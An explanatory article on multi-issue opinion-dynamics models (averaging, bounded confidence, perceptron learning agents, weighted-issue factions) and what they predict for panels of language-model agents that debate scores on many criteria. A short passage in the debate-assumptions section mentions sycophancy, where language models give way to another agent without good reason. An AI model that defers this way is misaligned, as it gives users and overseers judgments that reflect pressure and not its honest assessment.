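# Do AI agents that debate many criteria converge to moderation or split into factions? What multi-issue opinion models predict

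## What opinion models describe and how AI agents debate

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how views change in a group whose members influence one another. J. R. P. French published an early model in 1956 to explain what experimenters had seen in small groups. Physicists took up the subject in the 1970s because they thought that a society, like a magnet, might show large-scale regularities that arise from simple interactions among many parts. More recently, researchers have applied the same models to groups of language-model agents, which are language models that have a role or task, send messages to one another and can revise their answers.

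Suppose ten such agents score a draft report from 0 to 10 on each of twenty criteria, including accuracy, clarity and originality. Each agent first scores alone, then repeatedly reads the others' scores and critiques and revises its own scores. After many rounds, the agents could settle on one shared set of scores, divide into a lenient bloc and a harsh one, or each keep their own mixture of high and low marks. In one model from physics, the outcome depends on the number of criteria. Its agents split into hostile factions when there are few issues, but stay weakly opinionated and diverse when there are many. Whether language models would do the same depends on whether the model's assumptions hold for them.

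### The parts of a model

*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) reduces an opinion model to a network, a set of starting opinions and an update function. The agents are the points of the network. An opinion can be a yes or no, a position on a scale or, when the group discusses several issues, a list with one position per issue. (In evaluation, an issue is a criterion, and the full set of issues or criteria is the agenda.) Some models also track conviction, which is how strongly an agent holds an opinion and therefore how much contrary influence it takes to change the agent's mind. The network and a timetable determine which agents interact. All agents may hear each other at once, or the model may use pairwise updating, in which one agent hears another's opinion on one issue and then adjusts its own. Models differ mostly in the update function, which sets the size and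 direction of that adjustment.

The simplest update rule is averaging, which carries the name of Morris DeGroot, who proposed a version of it in 1974. An agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions in the group, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives it. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to one. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest score in the group cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Usually the range shrinks. Suppose each of the ten agents puts half its weight on its own score for clarity and half on the group's average. The gap between any two agents then halves in each round, so agents that began 8 points apart are a quarter of a point apart after five rounds.

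Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show that averaging with fixed weights leads to agreement from any starting point under the mild condition that every two agents give some weight to a common third. This fails when the group contains two separate subgroups whose members give weight only to one another, since each subgroup reaches its own agreement.

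Averaging also treats each topic separately, as Shirzadi and colleagues explain, so scores for clarity affect only later scores for clarity. Ten agents who average with the same weights throughout will therefore close their gaps on twenty criteria at the same rate as on two. The number of criteria can change the outcome only if the model links the criteria to one another.

### Why a limit on confidence produces clusters

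Models in which agents average their opinions tend to predict more agreement than real groups reach. In 1964, Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities had found. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later let each agent keep some attachment to its starting opinion. In an example of theirs that Hegselmann and Krause reproduce, four agents who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 end at 60, 60, 75 and 75, closer together but still not in agreement.

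Hegselmann and Krause themselves studied a different change, called bounded confidence. An agent averages only the opinions that lie within a fixed distance ε of its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

They drew 625 opinions at random between 0 and 1 and ran the rule from that same start with different values of the limit ε. With ε at 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. At 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and at 0.25 they all agreed. Those were single runs, but they then repeated the simulation fifty times at each of forty values of ε, with fresh random starts, and again found that as ε increased, the outcome changed from many opinions to two camps to agreement.

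The middle case shows that agents can split into two groups without repelling each other. An agent at the bottom of the scale has neighbours only above it, so it moves up, and an agent at the top likewise moves down. Opinions therefore cluster some way in from each end. The clusters draw in agents from the less crowded ranges beside them, including the centre, until the gap in the middle is wider than ε. After that, agents on one side take no account of agents on the other, and under this rule the gap never closes.

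Whether agents agree also depends on who meets whom. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), gives thresholds for very large groups whose opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. If each agent hears practically everyone at once, agreement needs a limit of only about 0.2. If agents meet in random pairs and move towards each other, complete agreement needs a limit above 0.5. A panel with a limit of 0.3 would therefore agree if its members all heard each other at once, but would leave some members outside the agreement if they met in random pairs.

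### Telling the outcomes apart

Consensus means that all agents hold the same opinions, whether mild or extreme. A faction is a group whose members agree with one another and oppose another group across the agenda. Moderation means weak conviction or middling positions. Moderate agents can still disagree, since a 4 and a 6 are both middling.

Persistent pluralism is a long-lived state in which many combinations of opinions coexist. It is easy to confuse with trapped dynamics, in which opinions change so slowly that the group stays near its starting state for the whole observation period. A trapped group looks pluralist only if it started that way; a group that started in two camps would still be in two camps.

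Hegselmann and Krause give a small example of how an agent can slow down enough for this to matter. One agent never changes its opinion. The other gives that opinion a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, and still converges to full agreement even though the weight keeps shrinking. If the weight is 1/t² instead, the second agent covers only half the distance, even though the weight never reaches zero.

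An evaluation panel usually reports an average, which cannot distinguish these outcomes. The table shows invented scores from four agents for accuracy, clarity and originality, in that order.

| Agent | Agreement | Two camps | Unrelated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 1, 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 9, 1 |
| D | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 9 |
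| Average | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

The draft averages 5 on every criterion in all three cases. The spread of scores distinguishes the agreeing panel from the other two, but not those two from each other, because both have two 9s and two 1s on every criterion. They differ only in how scores relate across criteria. An agent's accuracy score predicts its clarity and originality scores in the panel with two camps, but not in the panel with unrelated views. Starnini and colleagues call the first pattern issue alignment, and they treat it as a separate aspect of polarisation because the scores on each criterion alone don't reveal it.

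Overlap, which measures how alike two agents' whole sets of views are, allows an exact comparison of the two divided panels. Here, a pair's overlap is its average score across the criteria, with +1 for each criterion on which the two agents fall on the same side of the midpoint and −1 for each on which they fall on opposite sides. In the panel with two camps, every pair has an overlap of either 1 or −1. In the panel with unrelated views, every pair has an overlap of −1/3. When four agents split evenly on every criterion, the pairs cannot all be closer to 0 than this. The average overlap over all six pairs is −1/3 in both panels, so distinguishing them requires looking at the overlap of each pair.

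### How language-model agents debate

Most research on multi-agent debate uses some version of the procedure described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Each agent first answers the question without seeing any other answer. In every later round, all agents answer again at the same time, given the question and the previous round's answers from the agents they can observe. After the last round, a majority vote decides the group's answer. Choi and colleagues ran five agents for two, three or five rounds. They compared a version in which every agent sees all the others with a sparser network and with a version in which a central agent collects the answers and writes the updated one. In opinion-model terms, these versions differ in which agents interact.

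The agents' replies usually include reasoning as well as an answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which follows a framework by Du and colleagues, the other agents receive both in the next round. *CortexDebate* (2025) describes several designs that change what the agents read. In ChatEval, an extra agent summarises each round for the next one. In ReConcile, the agents state how uncertain they are about their answers. In Peer Review Debate, the closest of these designs to the panel with twenty criteria, the agents also evaluate one another's answers.

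Debates also differ in how they end. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a judge reads the exchange between two agents and must side with one of them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also uses a judge, but assigns each debater an answer to defend. Most opinion models fit assigned sides poorly, because the experimenter creates the disagreement and instructs the debaters to maintain it, even though this paper's prompt also tells them to adopt valid points.

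Choi and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy less than a plain vote on the agents' first answers. With agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the vote averaged 77% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74% for the best form of debate and 72% for a single agent. But a discussion that leaves accuracy unchanged can still change which agents agree with each other, and opinion models describe those patterns of agreement.

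### What a transfer from physics has to assume

Applying a result from the physics to such a panel requires two assumptions. One is that the agents start with independent opinions. Hegselmann and Krause could guarantee this by drawing their 625 starting points at random. In debate research, "independent" generally means only that no agent sees another's first answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for instance, each agent samples its first answer independently, but all the agents are alike. Ten samples from one model can differ by chance and still lean the same way, because the agents have a shared prior, a common leaning that comes from the same model or similar training.

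Such a leaning can determine where the group ends up. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange messages over networks of various shapes and turned each message into an opinion score. The agents typically reached consensus, with disagreement shrinking exponentially, and the speed depended on the network much as averaging predicts. Under DeGroot's rule, the final opinion should be a weighted average of the starting opinions, but it hardly depended on them. It depended strongly on the subject and the agents' inherent biases.

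The other assumption is that the modeller knows how an agent responds to disagreement. Averaging and bounded confidence both suppose that an agent moves towards what it hears, if it moves at all. Starnini and colleagues list two alternatives: an agent may move away from a message, or it may move further in the direction the message favours, whatever its own position. It is often impossible to tell these responses apart from a single revision. An agent at 3 that hears a 7 will go up whether it is averaging or taking the 7 as a reason for a higher mark. An agent at 8 that hears a 7 will go down if it is averaging, but up if it takes the 7 as a reason for a higher mark. If all the agents in a group respond in this last way and start out mildly favourable, they could move to extreme praise, which averaging would not produce.

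In the theory they built to explain their results, Choi and colleagues assume their own rule for how agents respond to each other's answers. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each answer it observes, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally. This amounts to averaging in which positions harden, because each new round counts for less as the tally grows. They prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from round to round, but the proof depends on agents updating this way.

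Real language models can give way to another agent without a good reason, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which models faced with conflicting evidence broke the rules of probability when revising their beliefs. According to the survey of earlier work in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), attempts to fit the classical rules to whole groups have had mixed success, though some small groups do follow the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

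The choice of language model seems to account for part of this. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule almost perfectly after twenty rounds of discussion, while agents running on Mistral Large fit it worst and probably formed their opinions by some other mechanism. A prediction that holds for a panel of DeepSeek agents may therefore fail for a panel of Mistral agents, even when both judge the same draft on the same twenty criteria.

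## The learning-agent model in which few issues divide and many issues trap

The result about long agendas comes from *Opinion Dynamics of Learning Agents* (Vicente, Martins and Caticha, 2008), a preprint that became a journal article in 2009. The paper addresses a puzzle about democracies, where disagreement lasts for a very long time even though people tend to conform to those they talk to. The agents in its model can discuss any number of issues, and they always move towards the opinions they hear.

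### How an agent forms an opinion and changes it

Each agent is a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, which sorts its inputs into two classes. An issue is a list x of N numbers, each describing one aspect of it, such as its economic or religious side. The agent has its own list J of N weights, which no other agent can see. To form an opinion, it multiplies each number in x by the corresponding weight and adds up the products to get the sum J·x. The agent is in favour if the sum is positive and against if it is negative. The size of the sum is the agent's conviction.

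For example, suppose an agent with weights J = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) considers an issue with three aspects, x = (1, 1, −1). The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent is mildly in favour.

Other agents learn only that it is in favour, and not how strongly. When agent i hears agent j's opinion σⱼ, which is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no, it changes its weights:

Jᵢ(new) = Jᵢ + (η/N) · W · σⱼ · x

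The learning rate η sets the size of the step. W is 1 if the two agents disagreed before the update and δ if they already agreed. An agent therefore learns only from disagreement when δ = 0, and equally from agreement and disagreement when δ = 1.

Vicente and colleagues draw the numbers in each issue at random, scaled so that x·x is roughly N. With this scale, a disagreement moves the sum J·x by η towards the other agent's side, and an agreement moves it by ηδ. If η = 1 and δ = 0.01, the agent at 0.4 drops to −0.6 and changes its mind when it hears a no, but rises to 0.41 when it hears a yes.

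Because an agent uses the same weights for every issue, discussing one issue can change its opinion on another. After hearing the no, the agent in the example had weights of about 0.17, −0.13 and 0.63. Its sum on the issue (1, 1, 1), which resembles the first issue, falls from 1 to 0.67. Its sum on (1, 0, 1) stays at 0.8 because that issue is perpendicular to the first, meaning that multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. DeGroot's averaging has no such link between issues.

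### Why any weight on agreement feeds factions

Vicente and colleagues begin with a single issue and put the agents on a ring, where each hears one of its two neighbours at a time. The agents start with random weights, so the ring begins with many short runs of neighbours who agree. An agent in the middle of a run hears only agreement. If δ is above zero, each exchange adds ηδ to its conviction, which grows without limit in proportion to the number of exchanges. An agent at the edge of a run has one neighbour who agrees and one who doesn't, and its conviction stays close to zero.

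Simulations with 100 agents produced this pattern with δ at 0.1 and at 1. The convictions of two groups moved steadily in opposite directions, while those of a small third group, the agents on the borders, stayed around zero.

A small δ slows this process but doesn't prevent it. At δ = 0.01, an agent needs a hundred agreements to offset one disagreement, but an agent deep inside a run has no disagreements to offset. The borders between runs also become harder to shift. For a border to move one place, disagreement must wear down all the conviction that the next agent has built up, and that conviction grows the longer the faction exists. Eventually the borders stop moving, and the ring stays divided.

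With δ = 0, agreement has no effect, so an agent's conviction can never rise above its starting level or one step η, whichever is higher. Agents on a border change sides easily, so the borders wander, and when two borders meet, the run between them disappears. The average length of a run grows with the square root of time until one opinion covers the ring. On a single issue, then, agents who learn only from disagreement reach a weakly held consensus.

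At the other extreme, δ = 1, the single-issue model is the one Martins (2007) introduced in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*. Each agent privately assigns a probability to option A being better than option B, and publicly backs the option it considers more likely to be better. It treats each neighbour's choice as evidence and updates by Bayes's rule. If it believes that neighbours choose correctly 70% of the time, each choice it sees shifts its log-odds by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Learning from agreement is reasonable under this reading, since each additional person who backs A provides more evidence for A. But the agents may be wrong to count the same neighbours repeatedly, as though each repetition were new evidence.

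Martins ran this model on a square grid of 2,500 agents, each starting with a conviction weak enough for a single contrary neighbour to overturn. After each agent had updated about 800 times on average, many were around 800 steps from changing their minds, which means they had heard almost nothing except agreement. Such an agent gives the other option a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵. If agents believe that neighbours are right only 50.1% of the time, the same 800 steps leave the other option with a probability of just under 4%, but it still takes some 800 contrary opinions to change the agent's mind.

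This outcome depends heavily on fixed neighbours. In *Mobility and Social Network Effects on Extremist Opinions*, Martins (2008) ran the same rule on a grid of 4,096 agents. With fixed links to near neighbours, two extreme camps survived. When he replaced the grid with random links, eight per agent on average, one opinion won a large majority and a small minority of extreme dissenters remained. He also let pairs of agents swap places. Very rare swaps changed nothing. At an intermediate rate, where agents updated 250 to 500 times between moves, many more agents had weak opinions. With frequent swaps, nearly everyone ended up strongly on the same side. Martins argues that even rare swaps would eventually lead to consensus, because every agent would meet every other and a small majority then tends to grow.

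In the usual language-model debate, every agent reads every other agent, so no group is sheltered from outside opinions. The model therefore predicts strong consensus on a single criterion rather than factions, even if the agents learn from agreement.

Two later papers from the same group also suggest that δ does not cause division by itself. *Agent-based Social Psychology* (Caticha and Vicente, 2010) and *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues, 2013) use δ to represent how much people rely on information that confirms their views. In both papers, the agents respond to each other's opinion on one average issue, and the list of weights always has length 1. A higher δ makes these agents more alike. The fixed length is probably an important part of the reason, since it limits conviction and keeps agents from becoming ever harder to persuade.

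### What changed with 4, 40 and 1,000 issues

For the main experiment, Vicente and colleagues used a ring of 10,000 agents, with N = 100, η = 1 and δ = 0.01. They ran it once each with 1, 4, 40 and 1,000 issues. In each exchange, a randomly chosen agent heard a random neighbour's opinion on a random issue from the agenda. They took the measurements after each agent had heard a neighbour about a million times on average.

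With few issues, the agents formed clearly identifiable factions whose members had extreme convictions. With more issues, conviction inside the factions weakened and the agents' views became more varied. At 1,000 issues, the agents showed no sign of converging. The overlaps between them had the same distribution as overlaps between random lists of 100 numbers, which cluster around 0 with a typical spread of 0.1.

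Overlap here compares two agents' hidden weights rather than their stated opinions. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one pictures them as arrows, and it is written ρ. Vicente and colleagues use it to give the chance that two agents disagree on a random issue:

P(disagree) = arccos(ρ) / π

The formula follows from the geometry. An agent's weights divide the space of possible issues into a half the agent favours and a half it opposes. If the arrows of two agents are at an angle θ, so are the boundaries between their halves, and the agents disagree only on issues that fall in the two wedges between those boundaries. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so agents with an overlap of 0 disagree half the time, those with an overlap of 0.5 a third of the time, and those with 0.9 still about 14% of the time.

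At δ = 0.01, conviction grows on average only while fewer than about one exchange in a hundred is a disagreement. By the formula, two agents who meet on random issues would need an overlap above 0.999 to stay below that rate, so agents who are merely similar will keep weakening each other's convictions.

Vicente and colleagues also argue that more issues slow the group down. Each exchange moves an agent's weights along the direction of the issue under discussion. In a space with very many dimensions, random issues are nearly perpendicular, so steps on different issues do not add up in a straight line. Someone who takes 40 equal steps in mutually perpendicular directions ends up only √40, or about 6.3, steps from the start, rather than 40. The average progress per step is therefore 1/√40 of a step, or 1/√P for P issues.

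They apply the same reasoning to how closely an agent lines up with the average issue x̄, which is the mean of all the issues on the agenda. After n exchanges, they estimate

|J| ~ √(n/N),  |x̄| ~ √(N/P),  J·x̄ ~ √n/P

where the bars mean the length of a list. Dividing J·x̄ by the two lengths gives an overlap of about 1/√P, whatever the number of exchanges. Five simulations with 100 agents, this time with N = 400 and δ = 1, roughly followed that curve. Vicente and colleagues call the match reasonable but not precise, since the argument ignores correlations and the limited size of the simulated system.

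To see how spreading a discussion over more issues affects conviction, suppose that η = 1 and δ = 0.01, the issues are unrelated, and an agent starts with a conviction of 0.4 on each. The agent then hears 1,000 agreements in total, spread evenly over the issues.

| Issues | Agreements per issue | Conviction afterwards | Disagreements needed to reverse it | Total agreements needed to reach 10.4 on every issue |
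|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.4 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 2.9 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.65 | 1 | 40,000 |

With one issue, the agent has become stubborn. With 40, it has heard the same amount of agreement, but the first neighbour who disagrees with it on any issue will change its mind on that issue.

### Whether a long agenda brings moderation

Vicente and colleagues conclude that a society that debates many subjects is less likely to develop extremists than one that debates a few subjects, or many highly correlated ones. In their simulations, agents that debated many issues held their opinions weakly, but they did not converge on middling positions. At 1,000 issues, a typical pair of agents disagreed on about half the issues, as much as two agents who had never exchanged an opinion.

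Vicente and colleagues also state that they found no phase transition, meaning a threshold at which the behaviour changes abruptly. The slowdown is gradual, and there is no particular number of criteria in the model, such as twenty or forty, that is enough to be safe from factions.

Much of the effect arises because the total number of exchanges stays the same however many issues are on the agenda, so each of 40 issues gets a fortieth of the discussion. As the last column of the table shows, an agent needs 40 times as many agreements to become as stubborn on all 40 issues as it was on one. Vicente and colleagues similarly note that the spread of convictions depends only on n/P, the number of exchanges per issue. They add that rescaling time in this way doesn't remove the whole effect, because an agent's average conviction and its overlap with the average issue still fall as 1/√P.

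However, that remaining 1/√P need not be a sign of weak conviction. If an agent held equally firm views on P unrelated issues and picked its side on each by tossing a coin, its yeses and noes would mostly cancel out in the average, and its overlap with the average issue would also be about 1/√P. So we would expect a decline at that rate if an agent's opinions on different issues were independent of each other.

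The update rule gives good reason to expect this. When issues are unrelated, an exchange on one leaves conviction on the others unchanged, as with (1, 0, 1) in the example above. The group is in effect holding P separate debates, each at 1/P of the speed. Each debate can produce its own camps, but the borders between camps will lie at different places on the ring for different issues, so two distant agents might be opponents on the first issue and allies on the second. With four unrelated issues there are sixteen combinations of opinions, and nothing in the rule favours the two in which an agent says yes to everything or no to everything. Factions that oppose each other on every issue, like the two camps in the invented panel of four, would form only if the issues were related.

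The time budget also matters when applying the result to language models. In the panel with twenty criteria, every agent reads the others' scores on all of them in each round. A longer list therefore adds to the total discussion without reducing the discussion of each criterion. So the dilution that weakens conviction in the learning-agent model would not occur unless the agents paid less attention to each criterion as the list grew.

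The time budget does not fully explain why the agents in the run with 1,000 issues ended up with unrelated views. Each agent heard a neighbour about a million times, so each issue came up about 1,000 times per agent. If the issues had been unrelated, 1,000 agreements on each would have raised every conviction by 10, the same gain as in the first row of the table, and that would have been enough for factions to harden.

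A likely reason is that the argument for the 1/√P slowdown treats the issues as practically perpendicular, which assumes far fewer issues than dimensions. Here there were 1,000 issues in a space of 100 dimensions, which has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions.

Two random issues in 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative. Under the update rule, an exchange on one issue therefore moves conviction on the other by about a tenth as much, up or down. If these side effects have random signs, then with 40 issues the other 39 together move an agent's conviction on an issue by about 0.6 times as much as exchanges on that issue do (0.1 × √39). With 1,000 issues, the other 999 move it by more than three times as much. An agent's opinion on an issue then depends mostly on what it has heard about other issues, and agreement no longer reliably strengthens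 it.

If that is right, the runs with 40 and 1,000 issues show weak conviction for somewhat different reasons. A run with 1,000 issues in, say, 100,000 dimensions would help separate these reasons, but Vicente and colleagues report none. Under at least one other rule, factions can form even when issues outnumber dimensions. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposed camps with 100 issues in 30 dimensions, using a later model whose agents also learn whom to trust.

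The update rule implies that agents keep changing their minds when there are many issues, although the abstract of the 2008 paper describes these dynamics as trapped. Agents with random weights disagree in about half of their exchanges, and with η = 1 and N = 100 each disagreement moves an agent's list of weights by a distance of about 0.1. If the list starts with length 1, as it did in the single-issue simulations, a few hundred exchanges can leave it with little resemblance to the original, and each agent had a million exchanges. The overall pattern stays the same, in that pairs of agents have unrelated views at both the start and the end, while the views themselves may have changed many times.

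For the same reason, a random start can't show whether a long agenda would break up existing factions. Testing that would require a run that starts with the agents in two camps. The paper also doesn't specify which pairs of agents the reported overlaps compare. This matters because nearly all pairs on a ring of 10,000 agents are far apart, so the distribution over all pairs could look random even if every agent largely agreed with its neighbours.

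The evidence for the multi-issue result is also thin because it consists of a single run for each of four agenda lengths, all with the same δ and the same ring. Vicente and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that each agent is always consistent because it applies one list of weights to everything without error. They think it would be more realistic to allow several lists or some noise in the decisions.

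### When all agents update at once

Vicente and colleagues also analyse a version of their model in which all agents update at the same time, as language models usually do in debates, and its results are rather different. Each agent on the ring hears only the neighbour on one side. Every step introduces a new random issue that never recurs, so the agenda is effectively unlimited. When N is very large, the randomness averages out, and the overlaps between agents follow differential equations that one can solve numerically and sometimes by hand. The method builds on *Interacting Neural Networks*, in which Kinzel, Metzler and Kanter studied networks that train one another.

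With δ = 0, the outcome depends on the learning rate. Kinzel and colleagues explain this geometrically for two agents. Each learning step has one component that brings the agents' weights closer together and another, at right angles to it, that pushes them apart. When steps are small, the first component dominates and the agents end up agreeing almost completely. When steps are large, the agents overshoot and can end up with opposite views, even though each is learning to copy the other.

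For K agents who start with unrelated views, Kinzel and colleagues found that every pair settles at the same overlap ρ, which satisfies

η / J₀ = √(2π) · (1 − ρ) / [arccos(ρ) · √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)]

Here J₀ is the length of each agent's list of weights at the start. The formula relies on the average of all the agents' weights staying constant during the discussion. It stays constant because whenever one agent takes a step, another takes an equal step in the opposite direction.

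According to the equation, larger groups end up with less agreement at a given learning rate, and in very large groups the overlap approaches 0. For example, if the starting length is 1, an overlap of 0.9 between every pair requires a learning rate of about 0.18 in a group of 10 and about 0.019 in a group of 1,000.

Even at very high learning rates, the agents in this version usually spread out evenly rather than splitting into two factions. Kinzel and colleagues found that they do so until every pair has an overlap of −1/(K − 1), which for four agents is −1/3, the same value as in the invented panel with unrelated views. In some simulations with an even number of agents, weights of fixed length and a high learning rate, the agents did split into two opposed clusters, but Kinzel and colleagues concluded that this split would not be stable in a system with unlimited dimensions.

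With δ = 1, the group can always come to rest in complete consensus, however many issues there are. Progress toward consensus keeps slowing, because the arrows that represent the agents' weights keep getting longer, and a step of the same size turns a long arrow less than a short one. In simulations with N = 100, Vicente and colleagues measured the overlaps after 10,000 and 100,000 issues. Groups that were not too large reached consensus. In larger groups, the average overlap was inversely proportional to the number of agents. The paper does not give a group size at which consensus becomes unreachable.

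Learning from agreement thus has nearly the opposite effect here from its effect on the one-issue ring, where agents heard the same neighbour agree with them repeatedly and only became surer of their opinion. When every issue is new, an opinion the agent already shares still carries some information about how its neighbour weighs things in general, so learning from it brings the two closer. Kinzel and colleagues found the same in pairs of networks. Those that also reinforced their agreements converged, while those that learned only from disagreement could drift into opposition.

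A panel of ten language models resembles this version in size and timing, but it judges the same criteria in every round, and each member usually reads all the others. If such agents updated in small steps, or learned from agreement as well as disagreement, a long list of criteria would not by itself prevent consensus.

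## Whether other models agree that more issues mean less division

In the learning-agent model, all issues are equally important and agents never move away from an opinion they hear. Other multi-issue models change one or both of these assumptions. In some of them, adding issues prevents factions, but in others it breaks the group into fragments or leaves two factions as firmly opposed as before.

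### When some issues matter more than others

In *When minor issues matter*, Mintz, Simonson and colleagues (2026) model agents that answer yes or no on every issue. Each issue has a weight that is the same for all agents, and the weights add up to 1. The similarity of two agents is the total weight of the issues on which they agree.

At each step, a random agent discusses a random issue with another random agent. The agent copies the other's opinion on that issue if their similarity is above a threshold (they are friends) and takes the opposite opinion if it is below (they are enemies). For example, if the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.45, two agents who agree only on the heaviest issue have a similarity of 0.4. They are enemies, so when they discuss that issue, one of them abandons the opinion they share. If they also agreed on the lightest issue, their similarity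 would be 0.5, and they would copy each other instead.

Unless agents also change opinions at random, opinions settle permanently only when everyone holds the same ones or when two factions oppose each other on every issue. In any other state, some friends still differ on an issue or some enemies still agree on one. The third outcome, persistent pluralism, is a state in which every combination of answers is about equally common. It isn't permanent, but it can last extremely long in a large population.

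For four issues with weights w₁ to w₄, from heaviest to lightest, Mintz and colleagues found these patterns:

Factions are possible: w₃ + w₄ < threshold < w₁ + w₂

Factions always form: min{max{w₁, w₃ + w₄}, w₂ + w₃} < threshold < w₁ + w₂

Pluralism: threshold > w₁ + w₂

With weights of 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the middle line shows that factions always form for thresholds between 0.22 and 0.82. The lower limit is the smaller of w₂ + w₃, which is 0.22, and the larger of w₁ and w₃ + w₄, which is 0.70. The upper limit is w₁ + w₂. With weights of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, the range is only 0.47 to 0.53. The table adds the other outcomes, using the paper's full classification of four-issue weights.

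| Weights | Consensus | Consensus or factions | Always factions | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |
| 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | below 0.27 | none | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.47, and above 0.53 |

Both agendas have four issues, but factions always form at 60% of the possible thresholds on one and at 6% on the other. If the four weights were equal, w₃ + w₄ and w₁ + w₂ would both be 0.5, and the range of thresholds at which factions always form would shrink to zero.

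The update rule explains the difference. With the unequal weights and a threshold of 0.5, two agents are friends exactly when they agree on the heaviest issue. Agents never change sides on that issue, because friends already agree on it and enemies already disagree. On the other three issues, agents copy their own side and contradict the other, which makes the two sides mirror images of each other. Chance fluctuations eventually make each side uniform, so the three unrelated issues end up dividing the agents the same way the heaviest one does.

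With the nearly equal weights and a threshold of 0.4, agents are friends if they agree on any two issues. Copying favours neither answer, since it is equally likely to turn a yes into a no or a no into a yes. But two agents who agree on only one issue are enemies, and when that issue comes up, one of them changes its answer. More pairs share the majority's answer than the minority's, so the majority loses more members through these changes, which keeps each issue close to an even split. Mintz and colleagues show that the whole population then converges to an even mixture of all sixteen combinations.

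### How one minor issue can break up two factions

In one simulation by Mintz and colleagues, 100 agents discussed three issues with weights of about 0.3336, 0.3333 and 0.3331. The threshold for friendship was about 0.3340, so two agents had to agree on at least two issues to be friends. The population split into two factions. The researchers then added a fourth issue with a weight of 0.0017 and gave each agent a random opinion on it. The factions dissolved, and every combination of opinions became about equally common.

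Before the new minor issue was added, two agents who agreed on one major issue were enemies. If they also agreed on the new issue, their similarity was at least 0.3341, just above the threshold. Many pairs from opposite factions needed only one random change of opinion to reach this level of agreement.

But the agents did not come to agree. If the factions were equal in size, pairs disagreed on half the issues on average, both before and after. Most pairs now agreed on some issues and disagreed on others, as in the invented panel with unrelated views.

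The effect also requires fairly narrow conditions. The threshold must be above the largest weight and below the sum of the two smallest, which in this simulation left a window only 0.001 wide. Only two of the fourteen possible classes of four-issue weights have such a window, although these windows become more common with more issues. The population also needs some variety of opinion when the new issue arrives. Here it came from random changes of opinion, which happened in one step in a thousand. Without them, two settled factions and one new issue produce only four combinations of opinions, and the population soon settles again. In most cases the population returned to the type of state it had been in before.

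Mintz and colleagues found no case in which adding an issue made factions more likely, but they warn in their discussion that a minor issue can sometimes stabilise factions. Both could be true, since an issue might prolong an existing division without making a new one more likely, but they give no example in the main text.

In a more realistic version of the model, where agents differed in how they weighted the issues, pluralism became more common. In another, where opinions on important issues changed more slowly, agents settled the minor issues first, but the possible outcomes stayed the same.

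A panel of ten agents may be too small for this kind of pluralism. Twenty yes-or-no criteria allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and ten agents can hold at most ten of them. Pluralism lasts in a large population because only an extremely unlikely fluctuation could end it, but fluctuations in a group of ten are large. Mintz and colleagues expect that pluralism usually gives way to factions when it ends, because factions require all but two combinations to disappear and consensus requires the loss of one more.

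### How much agreement agents need before they interact

In the weighted model, agreement on one issue can make up for disagreement on another. Tan and Cheong (2017), in *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics*, also studied agents for whom it cannot. Their model extends bounded confidence to several issues, each with opinions from 0 to 1. In the strictest version, each agent averages its opinions only with those of agents within 0.1 of it on every issue.

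With 1,000 agents, this rule left an average of 3.9 clusters on one issue, 14 on two, 442 on four and 999.97 on ten. Two random opinions lie within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time, so the probability that two random agents are close enough on all ten issues to interact is 0.19¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 million. Of the roughly 500,000 pairs of agents, only 0.03 on average can interact. Almost every agent therefore keeps its starting opinions, which makes this a case of trapped dynamics.

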